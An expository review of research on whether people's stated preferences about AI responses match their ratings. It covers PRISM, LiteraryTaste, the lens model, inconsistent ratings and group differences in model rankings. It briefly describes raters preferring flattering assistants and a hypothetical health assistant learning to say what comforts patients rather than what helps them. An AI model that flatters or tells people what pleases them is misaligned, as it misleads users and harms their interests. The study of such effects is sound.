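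These experiments measure how much people in general approve of different assistants, but not whether each person's approval matches what that person had asked for. To check whether individuals reward the candour they ask for, researchers could ask people how much they want, randomly assign them a candid or flattering assistant, and see whether those who asked for more candour rate the candid one higher than the others do.

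### Creative writing

Creativity has no right answer to check against, so researchers have to compare a person's choices with the tastes that person reports. *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for 60 readers from English-speaking countries. The readers first reported how much they read, why, and in which genres, and rated the importance of twelve qualities, such as original style, rich characters and a surprising plot. They then read 100 pairs of 150-word extracts and chose the one they preferred from each. The survey came first so that the extracts wouldn't influence how readers described their taste.

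Most of the extracts came from novels, stories and poems by human writers, but 600 of the 2,000 different pairs compared a human text with an AI-written one. Three readers judged each pair, and they agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (average kappa 0.14). Because they agreed so little, information about individual readers could improve predictions considerably.

Chung and colleagues tried many ways of predicting choices that they had held back. The statements in this table include the readers' demographic details.

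| Information about the reader | Method | Accuracy on held-back choices |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of their own choices | Fine-tuned language model | 75.7% |
| 90 of their own choices | Logistic regression | 62.4% |
| 90 of their own choices | A written profile, which OpenAI's o4-mini reads | 61.4% |
| Statements | Adjusting the weights of a shared logistic regression | 62.4% |
| Statements | A prompt to o4-mini | 61.4% |
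| Statements, with many readers' choices | Fine-tuned language model | 54.4% |

Chung and colleagues conclude that stated preferences were of limited use. The best method using stated preferences correctly predicted about 62% of new choices by readers in its training data, and 63% of choices by readers who weren't. The best method using a reader's own choices correctly predicted nearly 76%.

That 76% is probably too high. The fine-tuned model went through its training data ten times. After each pass, Chung and colleagues tested it on the ten choices they had held back, and they kept the best of the ten results. If a model made new random guesses after each pass, its best result would average about 74%. Real predictions change less between passes, so the inflation is probably smaller, but the result can't support a precise comparison.

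Although readers' statements predicted their choices poorly, 90 of their actual choices did no better with methods that didn't pick the best result in this way. Logistic regression on a reader's own choices reached about 62%, no better than the method that used statements to adjust a shared regression. o4-mini did equally well whether it read a profile based on 90 choices or only the reader's statements.

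Much of the 62% accuracy may come from tastes that readers share rather than from their statements, because the method starts with weights common to all readers and uses each person's statements to make a small adjustment. A language model that knew nothing about the readers could predict the majority's choice about as well as the best trained model, which was right 68% of the time. Adding the statements to prompts that already included five examples of a reader's choices raised accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model and the examples. This is better evidence that the statements contain some personal information.

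The survey and the choices between extracts also measured somewhat different things. A reader who considers a gripping plot very important is unlikely to find one in 150 words, and a love of historical fiction doesn't help much in choosing between two poems. Chung and colleagues suggest that their questions may have missed what matters to people when comparing short texts. They also suggest that 60 readers may be too few for a model to learn how stated preferences relate to choices, or that the stated preferences may be unhelpful or even contradict the choices.

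Some readers' choices did match their stated tastes. Chung and colleagues grouped the readers by the qualities their choices favoured, and one group of nine favoured suspense. All nine had said they enjoyed crime, mystery or thriller fiction. But the researchers looked for such matches after forming the groups, and many of the most common answers, such as reading to broaden one's view of the world, appeared in several groups with different tastes.

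LiteraryTaste measured stated preferences and choices in the same people, so it could in principle show a gap between what a person says they want and what they choose. It shows that a general reading survey poorly predicts choices between short extracts, but not that readers choose against their own wishes. It also didn't measure how much they wanted creativity from an AI. PRISM did, and its raters' scores showed no reliable link between the importance they gave to creativity and their liking for models that others found creative.

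People may also mean different things by creative writing. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) used five earlier datasets to estimate which features of a text predicted each reader's preferences. General readers mostly fell into one group and literary critics and other experts into another, with literature students spread across both. A critic and a general reader who both ask for creativity could therefore choose different stories and both get what they asked for.

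## Why do statements and ratings differ?

People's statements and ratings could differ because people don't know what sways them, researchers measure the wrong things, or people form some preferences only when asked. Some ratings may also be little more than noise. The evidence best supports the measurement explanation, in which the features researchers count don't match the qualities people name. But the explanations overlap, and no study has fully separated them.

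Each explanation makes its own prediction. The first two predictions in this table follow Chen and colleagues.

| Explanation | What researchers should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| People don't know what sways them | Statements match ratings poorly even when researchers measure the qualities people have in mind |
| The measures don't fit the words | The match improves as the measures get closer to what raters perceive |
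| People form preferences on the spot | Ratings shift with the wording, the order or the situation |
| Some ratings express no preference | The same person scores the same response very differently, for no apparent reason |
| Immediate appeal differs from considered judgement | People change their scores after time to think, check or use the answer |
| People answer to look good | Statements lean towards admirable qualities, especially where self-image is at stake |

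### Do people know what sways them?

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people have limited access to the causes of their own judgements. As Chen and colleagues summarise the argument, people explain a judgement with a theory about what should have mattered. The explanation is correct if the theory is, but people get it wrong when the real influence isn't obvious. A rater who believes that good answers are accurate would then name accuracy, whatever had influenced the rating. Earlier work, including a 1971 paper by Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, had found that the weights people say they give to different factors only partly match the weights researchers infer from their judgements.

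People can even explain choices they didn't make. *People confabulate with high confidence* describes experiments in which people picked the more attractive of two faces. On some trials, the experimenters then showed them the face they had rejected as if they had picked it, and people still gave reasons for preferring it. People can evidently make up reasons afterwards, but the experiments don't show that the reasons they give for real choices are usually wrong.

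More recent experiments found that people know a lot about how they make choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between pairs of rental homes, each described by nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. People then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlation per person was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. It was 0.57 in a third study, where people chose between real films and had to watch the trailer for one of their choices.

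About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Excluding them, the average correlations for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82. Morris and colleagues also paid other people to study someone's choices and infer that person's weights. These observers did worse than the choosers, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so the choosers weren't just inferring their weights from what they had chosen. Decision scientists had predicted an average correlation of only 0.44 for homes.

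Older studies may have underestimated self-knowledge because they assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds up the results. Morris and colleagues estimate that only 40% of people in their studies did this. The rest used shortcuts, such as judging by a single attribute or counting how many attributes favoured each option.

People find it harder to report what drives their ratings of AI responses than what drives their choices from a table. Morris and colleagues told people at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and asked afterward how much weight they had given each feature. PRISM's raters used sliders to say how important each quality was to them before they saw any responses. The table also listed each home's size, whereas PRISM's raters weren't shown how factual an answer was. PRISM's raters still had some insight into what they rewarded, since their comments about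 length predicted how much weight they gave it.

### What raters perceive and what researchers count

According to the lens model, which psychologists developed from Egon Brunswik's work in the 1950s, people judge qualities they can't observe directly by inferring them from cues they can observe. Ana, the invented rater who scored four answers about the Berlin Wall, may not remember when it fell. But she can see that one answer is longer, gives several dates and reads smoothly, so she infers that it is factual.

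Suppose that 80 extra words make an answer seem 12 points more factual to Ana, and that each point of perceived factuality adds 2 points to her score. Length then accounts for 12 × 2 = 24 of the 30 points by which she preferred the longer answers. Ana would be right to say that she rewards factuality, and a researcher counting words would be right to say that she rewards length. She may know exactly how much she values factuality without realizing that longer answers seem more factual to her. And if she doesn't notice a wrong date, it hardly changes how factual the answer seems, so accuracy has little weight in her ratings even though she cares about it.

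PRISM's data fit this account. For five of the seven attributes, Chen and colleagues found that the feature most closely linked to raters' perceptions was one the survey didn't cover. For factuality it was length, and for helpfulness it was refusal language, which made answers seem less helpful. Priorities also matched ratings more clearly with perceived profiles than with text proxies. If poor self-knowledge were the main problem, changing the measure should not have improved the match so much.

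But the profiles are also less noisy than the alternatives. When Chen and colleagues built profiles from two separate halves of the raters, the two versions correlated at 0.35 to 0.83, depending on the attribute. The fitted combinations of features predicted new raters' perceptions very weakly, with correlations of 0.01 to 0.12. Lower noise may therefore explain part of the profiles' advantage.

Chen and colleagues also consider whether people think more abstractly when they answer a survey than when they rate responses. Psychologists have found that people think more abstractly about things that feel distant, and AI in general is more distant than an answer on the screen. To test this explanation, researchers would need to ask about the same quality in both abstract and concrete terms. PRISM's survey asked about factuality in general, while its raters brought up length in comments on particular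 conversations, so both the quality and the level of abstraction changed.

Raters may also mean different things by the same word. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of "helpful" in *Position*, the published conference version of *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. One rater may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical enough to act on. Each could apply their own meaning consistently, so asking them to rate the same response again wouldn't reveal the difference.

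### How consistent are people's judgements?

In its full form, the lens model has two regressions on the same cues. One predicts a person's judgements and the other predicts the truth. If the parts that the regressions fail to explain are unrelated, then:

accuracy = matching × predictability × consistency

Accuracy is the correlation between the person's judgements and the truth. Predictability is how well the cues predict the truth, and consistency is how well the cues predict the person's judgements. Matching is the correlation between the two regressions' predictions.

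*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) averaged these quantities over 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers; the version published in 2008 covers 249 tasks. Accuracy averaged 0.55, matching 0.81, predictability 0.79 and consistency 0.80. These averages don't measure self-knowledge, because none of them is calculated from the weights people say they use. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* criticises earlier meta-analyses in this field for not properly correcting for measurement error.

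The consistency of 0.80 in the lens studies gives a rough standard for PRISM. It means that the cues account for about 64% of the variation in a person's judgements (0.80²). In PRISM, the twelve features, the model and the screen position together account for about 26% of the variation in scores within a conversation. Part of the difference is due to method, because the lens studies fit separate weights for each person and often gave people the cues directly. The rest could come from unmeasured cues or less consistent judgements in PRISM.

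### Preferences formed on the spot

People may not have a settled preference to report. In a 1995 paper on "the construction of preference", Slovic argued that people build a preference when someone asks, from whatever considerations seem relevant, rather than consulting a complete ranking they already have. Ghafouri and colleagues explain that this is why people may choose option A over option B but rate B higher. People also choose differently when they read about a 90% survival rate than when they read about a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing.

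On this view, raters think of general principles when they set the importance slider, and of whatever stands out in the response when they score it. One PRISM rater scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model twice, at 87 and 54. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the rater saw it as balanced once and evasive the other time.

One test of the effect of wording used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be, from 0 to 100. The test compared three pairs of requests that seemed to mean the same thing in different words. People's scores for the two versions were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other version. Differences of more than 30 points were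 more common on the reactor pair (24% of people) than on a pair of harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives (5%). A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and some people may have seen real differences between them.

PRISM's raters also rewarded different things in different situations. Chen and colleagues found that the weight on length was 1.38 points higher when the rater's prompt was one standard deviation longer. For most features, weights varied at least as much between one person's conversations as between people. Raters' preferences may still be stable, since a detailed question may deserve a longer answer. But raters can't use a single slider for each attribute to express preferences that depend on the question.

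Raters' slider answers don't seem to have depended much on which attribute they had just read about. PRISM showed the survey items in random order, and an attribute's position in the list changed its average importance by at most 1.4 points.

### Ratings that may express no preference

Some ratings may not express even a temporary preference. Survey researchers use the term "non-attitudes" for answers that people with no opinion give to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to several political questions had little connection with their answers to the same questions at another time.

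Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes in PRISM and found 44 cases in which a rater's scores for the same response, from the same model to the same prompt, differed by at least 15 points. The average difference was 35 points. One rater gave scores of 89 and 15 to the same accurate explanation of whether you can bury a geocache. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences formed on the spot, 4 as errors such as not reading the response, and 1 as a real but unsettled preference.

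These classifications depend on the researchers' view of what a person could plausibly care about. The researchers also chose the cases for their inconsistent scores, so the 25 non-attitudes don't show how common such ratings are among PRISM's 68,371 scores. In some cases, raters may have scored each answer against the others on the screen, so the same greeting could get 50 next to a livelier one and 100 next to a worse one.

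Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores to more than half of similar pairs. This probably overstates how inconsistent raters are. The paper's robustness check lists 14,576 conflicting pairs with matching prompts, but found only 44 cases where the response and model were also the same. Most of the pairs therefore probably compare different answers to the same question, which may deserve different scores.

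Their most striking result is that removing inconsistent people flipped the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. It comes from PluriHarms, where people judged requests to an AI, not its responses. The analysis had four steps:

1. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm. The researchers kept only the labels that all three agreed on.
2. For each person and theme with at least five prompts, they calculated the variance of that person's scores.
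3. They divided it by the average variance in random sets of the same person's scores. A ratio well below 1 means that the person scored prompts within a theme alike. A ratio near 1 means that the scores were no more alike than a random selection.
4. They split people at the median ratio. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew panels of five from everyone and from each half, and took the majority verdict, with a score of 50 as the cut-off for harmful.

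The verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did, compared with panels drawn from everyone. Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain how they got 18.6% from these counts. The 17 changes would be 18.6% of about 91 prompts, and all 28 would be 18.6% of about 151. If the percentage combines both counts, removing the less consistent half changed fewer than 18.6% of verdicts.

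Someone who judges carefully may also look inconsistent by this ratio. Suppose a theme contains five requests, from mild to extreme. A strict person scores them all at about 90, while a more permissive person gives them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 in order of severity. The permissive person's scores vary much more within the theme, even though they follow a clear rule. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters scored prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes harm ratings more lenient, but filtering out inconsistent raters could also flip verdicts by removing people with more permissive standards. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

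Random ratings can't explain the whole gap. They make weights less certain, but they don't favour long answers over short ones, so they wouldn't produce the large weight on length in PRISM on their own. Random errors in the importance sliders are a bigger problem for the comparison because they weaken the link between statements and weights.

Some inconsistency may arise because people change their minds between occasions, a possibility for which Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Keswani and colleagues and the one by Ghafouri and colleagues. To separate changes of mind from noise, researchers need people to rate the same responses several times. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per person, but PRISM's raters scored only about 49 responses each, few of them repeats.

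### Immediate appeal and looking good

A rating usually records what someone thinks of a response soon after reading it. They may think less of it after checking its claims or following its advice. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a health assistant that learns to tell patients what they find comforting in the moment instead of what helps them over time. The patients could sincerely want good medical advice and still like the comforting answer.

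PRISM-X is consistent with this explanation, since most raters still agreed with their old instructions but gave flattering responses higher ratings. However, they didn't rate the responses again after using them, so their first ratings can't be compared with a more considered judgement. In a better test, people would score some answers immediately and again a week later, once they knew how well the advice had worked.

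People may also exaggerate the priorities that make them look good. A rater gives up nothing by putting factuality at 95, and few people would want to admit that they like praise. Morris and colleagues warn that their results for homes and films may not extend to social choices, where people may hide their biases or prefer not to know about them.

*Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection* (2023) provides a design for studying this. Its five experiments, with 2,191 people, compared how much people said they wanted different outcomes with what they chose. One type of choice involved helping others, where people care about their self-image, and the other didn't raise that concern. A similar study of AI raters could compare how accurately they report the effects of flattery and of bulleted lists on their ratings. PRISM can't support this comparison because none of its importance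 sliders covers either.

### Which explanations could differ between groups?

Some measurement problems affect all raters. A text proxy that misses false dates will miss them whoever rates the answer. Exaggeration also makes little difference to comparisons between raters if everyone exaggerates equally. If every rater overstated the importance of factuality by 5 points, and the scale had room for it, the same raters would still give it the highest scores.

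One group's statements could appear to match its ratings less well because groups understand the same word differently. Suppose younger raters take "helpful" to mean informative and older raters take it to mean supportive. If researchers measured helpfulness by how informative a response is, younger raters' statements would appear to match their ratings better, even if both groups followed their priorities equally closely. Researchers can check for this by testing whether people from different groups who otherwise seem to want the same thing answer a particular survey item differently. Interviews about what people mean by the word would also help.

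Groups may also differ in which preferences they consider admirable to state, and cultures differ in how people use rating scales. Both could change what a group says it wants without changing what it rewards. Differences in the topics that groups choose could make them seem to reward length differently, even if they would have scored the same responses identically.

There is less reason to expect large differences in self-knowledge. Morris and colleagues found that accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the individual traits they tested, including reasoning ability and experience with the type of choice, reliably predicted accuracy. All of their samples came from the United States, so the results provide little evidence about differences between countries.

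Inconsistency may not differ much between groups either. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, gender, education, income and political views explained almost none of the variation in raters' inconsistency ratios. But this analysis of PluriHarms included only 97 people. And if the ratio partly measures how permissive someone is, it can't show whether some groups rate more randomly than others.

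## Do groups reward different things?

Groups of raters sometimes prefer different AI models. In the largest study, which covered the United States and the United Kingdom, preferences differed more by age than by politics or ethnicity. It is less clear which qualities each group rewards, because researchers have mostly compared how groups rank whole models. People within the same group also disagree a great deal.

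### Model rankings in PRISM

Kirk and colleagues compared how groups of PRISM's raters ranked the 21 models. They used the opening answers from 6,669 conversations by 1,246 raters, who each had equal numbers of conversations on free topics, values and controversial subjects. A model won a comparison if a rater scored its answer more than 5 points above another model's. To rank the models, they used a random walk that is more likely to move to a model that often beats the current one. The models where the walk would spend the most time rank highest.

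Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among raters in the United States than it did overall, Llama 2 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. The two larger shifts come from the smaller groups. PRISM has only 60 raters from Asia, who scored about 21 opening answers each, so each model received roughly 60 scores from them. When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 raters from the whole dataset, the results were so noisy that no model clearly stood out among the top ten. A seven-place shift in a group this small could therefore be mostly chance.

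Rankings also changed with the subject. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects but not when raters could choose any topic, while Claude 2 did the opposite. So differences between groups may partly reflect what their members asked about. Balancing the types of conversation reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, since raters still chose their own questions within each type.

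### Age, ethnicity and politics in HUMAINE

A later study, HUMAINE, had far more people in each group. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people from the United States and the United Kingdom compare 28 models. All three researchers work for Prolific, which also supplied PRISM's raters. They recruited people for 22 groups, each defined by country and either age, ethnicity or political affiliation, and collected 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons per group.

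Each person chose a subject and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns. They then chose the better model or called it a tie, both overall and on each of four qualities: how well the model did the task; its communication style; how smoothly the conversation went; and trust, ethics and safety.

Every rater has an age, an ethnicity and usually a political affiliation, so the researchers had to separate their effects. They gave each model a general skill score, plus an adjustment for each age band, ethnic group and political group. For a given rater, the advantage of model A over model B is then:

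d = (skill of A − skill of B) + (adjustments for A − adjustments for B) / √3

Each model's adjustment is the sum of its adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics, divided by √3 to keep the total on the same scale as a single adjustment. If young people liked a model whatever their politics, this method would attribute the preference to age. But it assumes that the effects simply add up, so it could miss a preference found only among young Republicans, for example.

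Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of the same age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in the United Kingdom. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked first overall, did better with older raters than with younger ones.

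Large shifts in rank can come from small differences in preference. The researchers turn the advantage d into a probability like this, where t controls how often raters call a tie:

probability of choosing A = e^d / (e^d + e^(−d) + t)

Suppose models A and B are evenly matched: each wins 45% of comparisons and 10% are ties. Then d is 0 and t is about 0.22. If one age group's adjustments raise d to 0.1, A wins about 50% of the time in that group and B about 41%. When several models have almost the same skill, a change of this size could move one of them past all the others. Many of HUMAINE's lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable.

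The rankings also don't show what younger raters liked about Magistral Medium. Across all raters, it came second for how smoothly the conversation went, but seventh for doing the task and twelfth for trust, ethics and safety, so younger people may care more about a smooth conversation. But raters chose their own subjects, so younger and older people may also have been judging answers to different questions.

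Political affiliation made less difference than age in these conversations. Petrova and colleagues grouped Americans as Democrats, Republicans or independents, and Britons by five parties. About 72% of the conversations were requests for information, and the most common subjects were health, sport and technology. Any political slant in the models would rarely show in answers about sport, for example. Ratings might differ more by party in conversations about abortion or immigration.

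Raters called a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become similarly safe, or that ordinary conversations don't give people enough to judge by. In either case, a group that cared more about safety would have had little chance to show it in its ratings.

Older raters called ties more often overall (12.5% of comparisons among people aged 55 and over, against 9.7% among those aged 18 to 34). The gap was wider when they rated how well the models did the task, with ties rising from 32% in the younger group to 39% in the older one. Rates were similar across all age groups for communication style, at 17% to 20%. Older people may find it harder to tell which model did a task better, or may care less about the differences they see.

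HUMAINE didn't compare raters by gender or education. The models it tested date from 2025 or earlier, so younger and older people may not differ in the same way in their preferences among today's assistants.

### Empathy and gender in advice about dilemmas

*Your Mileage May Vary* (Wang, Curry and Plaza-del-Arco, 2025) did compare men and women, using a much smaller dataset collected by other researchers. It contains over 1,300 comparisons of nine models' advice on personal dilemmas, such as what to do when a relative asks for money and you are short of money too. Raters also completed a questionnaire about how well they understand other people's feelings (cognitive empathy) and how much they share those feelings (affective empathy).

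Raters with above-average empathy ranked Llama 3 70B first or second, although it came fifth overall. Those with below-average empathy ranked Qwen1.5 110B first or second. Women tended to rank Llama higher and Qwen lower than men did, and they scored higher on both kinds of empathy, by 0.13 and 0.21 points on a five-point scale. Wang and colleagues suggest that empathy helps explain the differences between groups, but comparing one characteristic at a time can't separate the effect of gender from that of empathy.

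The difference between countries is much less reliable. Qwen1.5 110B's rank differed by up to seven places between British and American raters, but only 26 raters were American. If they made as many comparisons as everyone else, each model's rank among Americans depended on only about 20 comparisons. Empathy doesn't explain this difference well. The paper's discussion describes the British raters as more empathetic, but its table shows higher empathy scores for the Americans.

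This study also shows how a proxy such as a count of emotional words could hide what a group likes. Llama 3 70B used the fewest emotional words of the nine models, yet raters called it emotionally intelligent in 82% of its evaluations, compared with 58% for Qwen1.5 110B. In the example Wang and colleagues examined, Llama acknowledged the person's feelings for nearly half of its response before giving any advice. From the word count alone, a researcher might have concluded that empathetic raters prefer colder answers.

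### Similar choices between actions

Groups look much more alike when people choose between actions than when they choose between AI responses. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) collected about 23,000 judgements from 550 people, mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom. Each of 2,262 situations offered two courses of action, one showing a trait and the other its opposite. For example, if a colleague is spreading lies about you, confronting them shows assertiveness and letting it go shows the opposite. Ten people judged each situation.

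| Trait | Women | Men | Aged 18 to 34 | Aged 55 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 49% | 49% | 51% | 48% |
| Emotion regulation | 47% | 48% | 48% | 51% |
| Empathy | 41% | 43% | 47% | 42% |
| Impulsiveness | 42% | 42% | 43% | 41% |

The percentages show how often each group preferred the action that expressed the trait. Men and women never differed by more than 2 points, and raters from England and the United States never differed by more than 4. The largest gap in the table is for empathy, where the youngest raters chose the empathetic action 5 points more often than the oldest.

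These averages could hide disagreements that cancel out. Suppose women choose the assertive action in 70% of disputes at work and 30% of disputes at home, and men do the reverse. If the two kinds of dispute are equally common, both groups will average 50%, even though they differ on both kinds. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare the groups' choices in each situation or type of situation.

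Taubenfeld and colleagues' results are also compatible with those of Wang and colleagues. Participants in Taubenfeld and colleagues' study saw only short descriptions of the actions, so the study couldn't detect differences in how people like to receive advice. For example, two people who agree that someone should confront a colleague may still differ on whether they want brisk instructions or sympathy first.

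### Principles and weights for separate groups

Researchers can find out what a group rewards by extracting principles from its choices alone. Findeis and colleagues tried this with inverse constitutional AI on two groups of PRISM raters. They don't name the groups, but describe one as ranking Mistral 7B unusually high and the other as ranking Llama 2 7B unusually low, which matches the results for Africa and Asia. The first group's principles favoured concise responses. The second group's were more varied, but often favoured more detail.

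This is weak evidence that the two groups want different things. Findeis and colleagues used only the 30 pairs in which the first group preferred Mistral 7B to another model, and only the 80 pairs in which the second group rejected Llama 2 7B. If Mistral's answers are usually shorter than other models' answers, any set of pairs that Mistral won will suggest a preference for short answers, whoever chose them. A fairer test would use all of each group's choices and check the principles on new pairs.

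Regression offers a more direct comparison. Chen and colleagues let weights vary with raters' stated priorities, and researchers could also let them vary with group membership. For example, if the weight on length were 5 points outside a group and 2 points lower inside it, people in the group would still reward length, but by only 3 points. PRISM and Community Alignment both record enough about their raters for this analysis, which is the main reason *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) uses them. Researchers would still need to account for the subjects each group chose, because the weight on length in PRISM varies with the type of conversation.

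### Groups can only choose from what they see

A limited range of responses in a dataset can hide differences between groups. Two groups with opposite views on religion could still choose the same response if every response is secular. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) also discusses the limited range of responses in a dataset.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) had each of 21 models write four independent responses to each of a set of everyday requests, such as asking for travel recommendations. On average, only 15% of these sets of four responses included one that leaned towards traditional values, and 30% included one that put security above self-expression.

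They then asked a single model to write four responses together and make them "represent diverse values". This raised the two figures to 60% and 53%. They call the method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes a similar one less likely.

Community Alignment used this method to obtain its varied responses. The released dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At the start of each conversation, raters chose among three of these responses and one standard response from Llama. The raters came from a data-labelling platform, and 2,215 of them form national samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

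Zhang and colleagues also tested whether PRISM's responses vary enough to teach a model different values. They replaced the raters' choices with those of an AI judge that always favoured one value, such as tradition, and trained models on the judge's choices. The judge preferred models trained on PRISM's original responses to their untrained versions little more often than chance, but preferred those trained on the more varied responses in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. So if PRISM's groups seem to reward traditional values equally, that is poor evidence that they agree about tradition.

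### Differences within groups

Zhang and colleagues ran a separate survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries, with nationally representative samples from the polling company YouGov. Each person saw 20 of 60 requests and chose one of four responses to each. For most requests, two responses represented opposite values, a third balanced them, and the fourth was Llama's standard answer. The researchers scored each person from 0 (traditional) to 1 (secular) and from 0 (security) to 1 (self-expression), excluding choices of the standard answer.

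In all five countries, scores on both scales clustered around the middle, but many people leaned clearly one way or the other. Each country had people who preferred traditional, security-minded responses and others who preferred secular, self-expressive ones. Someone's country alone would therefore be a poor guide to which responses they would choose.

Some of this variation is probably noise. About 14 of each person's 20 requests concerned these two scales, so each score averages roughly seven choices if the scales were equally common. Even if people had picked at random from the three responses, their scores would have fallen on both sides of each scale, with a standard deviation of about 0.15. Researchers could check how much of the variation is real by testing whether people who chose traditional responses for half of the requests also did so for the other half.

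Even when groups clearly differ on average, most of the variation can be among raters in the same group. In Chen and colleagues' analysis of PRISM, the weight on length averaged 0.23, relative to the spread of each rater's own scores, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.17 between raters. As an invented example, suppose that half of the raters are young, with an average weight of 0.28, and half are old, with an average of 0.18. The gap between these groups is large compared with the overall average. Each group's average is 0.05 from the overall average, so the variance between the groups is 0.05² = 0.0025. The total variance is 0.17² = 0.0289, so age would account for only about 9% of it. If weights followed a bell curve within each group, a randomly chosen older rater would reward length more than a randomly chosen younger one about a third of the time.

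Kirk and colleagues found that PRISM's raters disagreed even when they asked nearly the same question. In one set of matching questions, seven religious and seven non-religious raters opened conversations by asking whether God exists. In the American sample matched to the census, raters chose the most popular model only 45% of the time when it was one of the options, compared with the 25% expected from picking at random among four answers. Some of this disagreement could come from inconsistent scoring or from one model answering better on a particular occasion, so it may not all reflect lasting differences between people.

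## Does the gap itself differ between groups?

Nobody has found a group whose members' ratings of AI responses follow their stated priorities more closely than another group's. But the few comparisons so far measured the responses' attributes poorly and used far too few raters, so they could have missed even a large difference. Differences in how groups use a slider or what they ask an AI about can also make the gap appear to differ when it doesn't.

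### The test as a formula

To measure how well statements match ratings, Chen and colleagues let the weight on an attribute rise or fall with the rater's stated priority. Testing whether the match differs between groups takes two more terms:

weight = β + (γ × S) + (λ × G) + (δ × G × S)

Here S is the rater's stated priority for the attribute, and G is 1 for raters in the group and 0 for everyone else. Outside the group, the weight is β when S is zero and rises by γ for each unit of S, as before. λ (lambda) is the extra weight that group members give the attribute when S is zero, so it measures whether groups reward different things. Inside the group, the weight rises by γ + δ for each unit of S, so δ (delta) measures the difference in the match itself. If γ and δ are both positive, statements match ratings better in the group than outside it.

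The four invented raters from earlier put the importance of factuality at either 90 or 50, and took either 20 or 4 points off for a wrong date. If 90 is coded as S = 1 and 50 as S = −1, the younger pair's weights are 12 + 8S and the older pair's are 12 − 8S. With the older pair as the group, β is 12, γ is 8, λ is 0 and δ is −16. The two pairs have the same average weight, so the whole difference between them is in δ.

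Groups can also reward different things when δ is zero, because their priorities can differ even if their ratings match those priorities equally well. If people do what they say, a group that cares more about factuality should reward it more. Suppose γ is 0.93 for everyone and one group's average priority for factuality is half a unit higher. That group's average weight for factuality will be about 0.47 points higher, even with λ and δ both at zero.

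Even researchers who care only about δ have to include λ in the model. Suppose a group gives an attribute extra weight for some unrelated reason, and its members also tend to call that attribute important. Without λ, the estimate of δ will include part of that extra weight, and the group's statements will seem to match its ratings unusually well.

Each attribute has its own δ, so the natural overall test is the average of the seven, as it was for γ.

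### Country and experience in PRISM

Chen and colleagues used the text proxies to estimate the average match separately for PRISM's two census-matched samples. It was 0.07 (standard error 0.22) in the United States and 0.08 (standard error 0.19) in the United Kingdom, neither distinguishable from zero.

They don't report a test of the difference between the countries, but their figures allow a rough one. The two samples contain different people, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.22² + 0.19²), or about 0.29. The estimated difference, δ, is 0.01, with a 95% interval from about −0.56 to 0.58. The match could be the same in both countries, or the difference between them could be several times as large as the match estimated in either.

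The results for experience with language models were equally unclear. About 10% of raters were not familiar with the models, 61% were somewhat familiar and 28% were very familiar. The estimated match was 0.26 points weaker among very familiar raters than among unfamiliar ones, although experienced users might plausibly know better what they like in an answer. The p-value of 0.255 implies a standard error of about 0.23, and so a 95% interval for the difference of roughly −0.71 to 0.19. Very familiar raters hardly differed from somewhat familiar ones (0.01, p = 0.97), and people who used language models at least weekly hardly differed from those who used them less (−0.08, p = 0.63).

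All of these comparisons rely on text proxies, which can hide a group difference because poor measures shrink δ just as they shrink γ. If the true difference in the match between two countries were 0.5, a proxy that correlated at only 0.1 with the quality raters respond to would show a difference of about 0.05. A study as noisy as the comparison between the United States and the United Kingdom would need around 80,000 raters per country to detect that reliably. Perceived profiles showed a much clearer match across the whole sample, but Chen and colleagues don't use them to compare groups.

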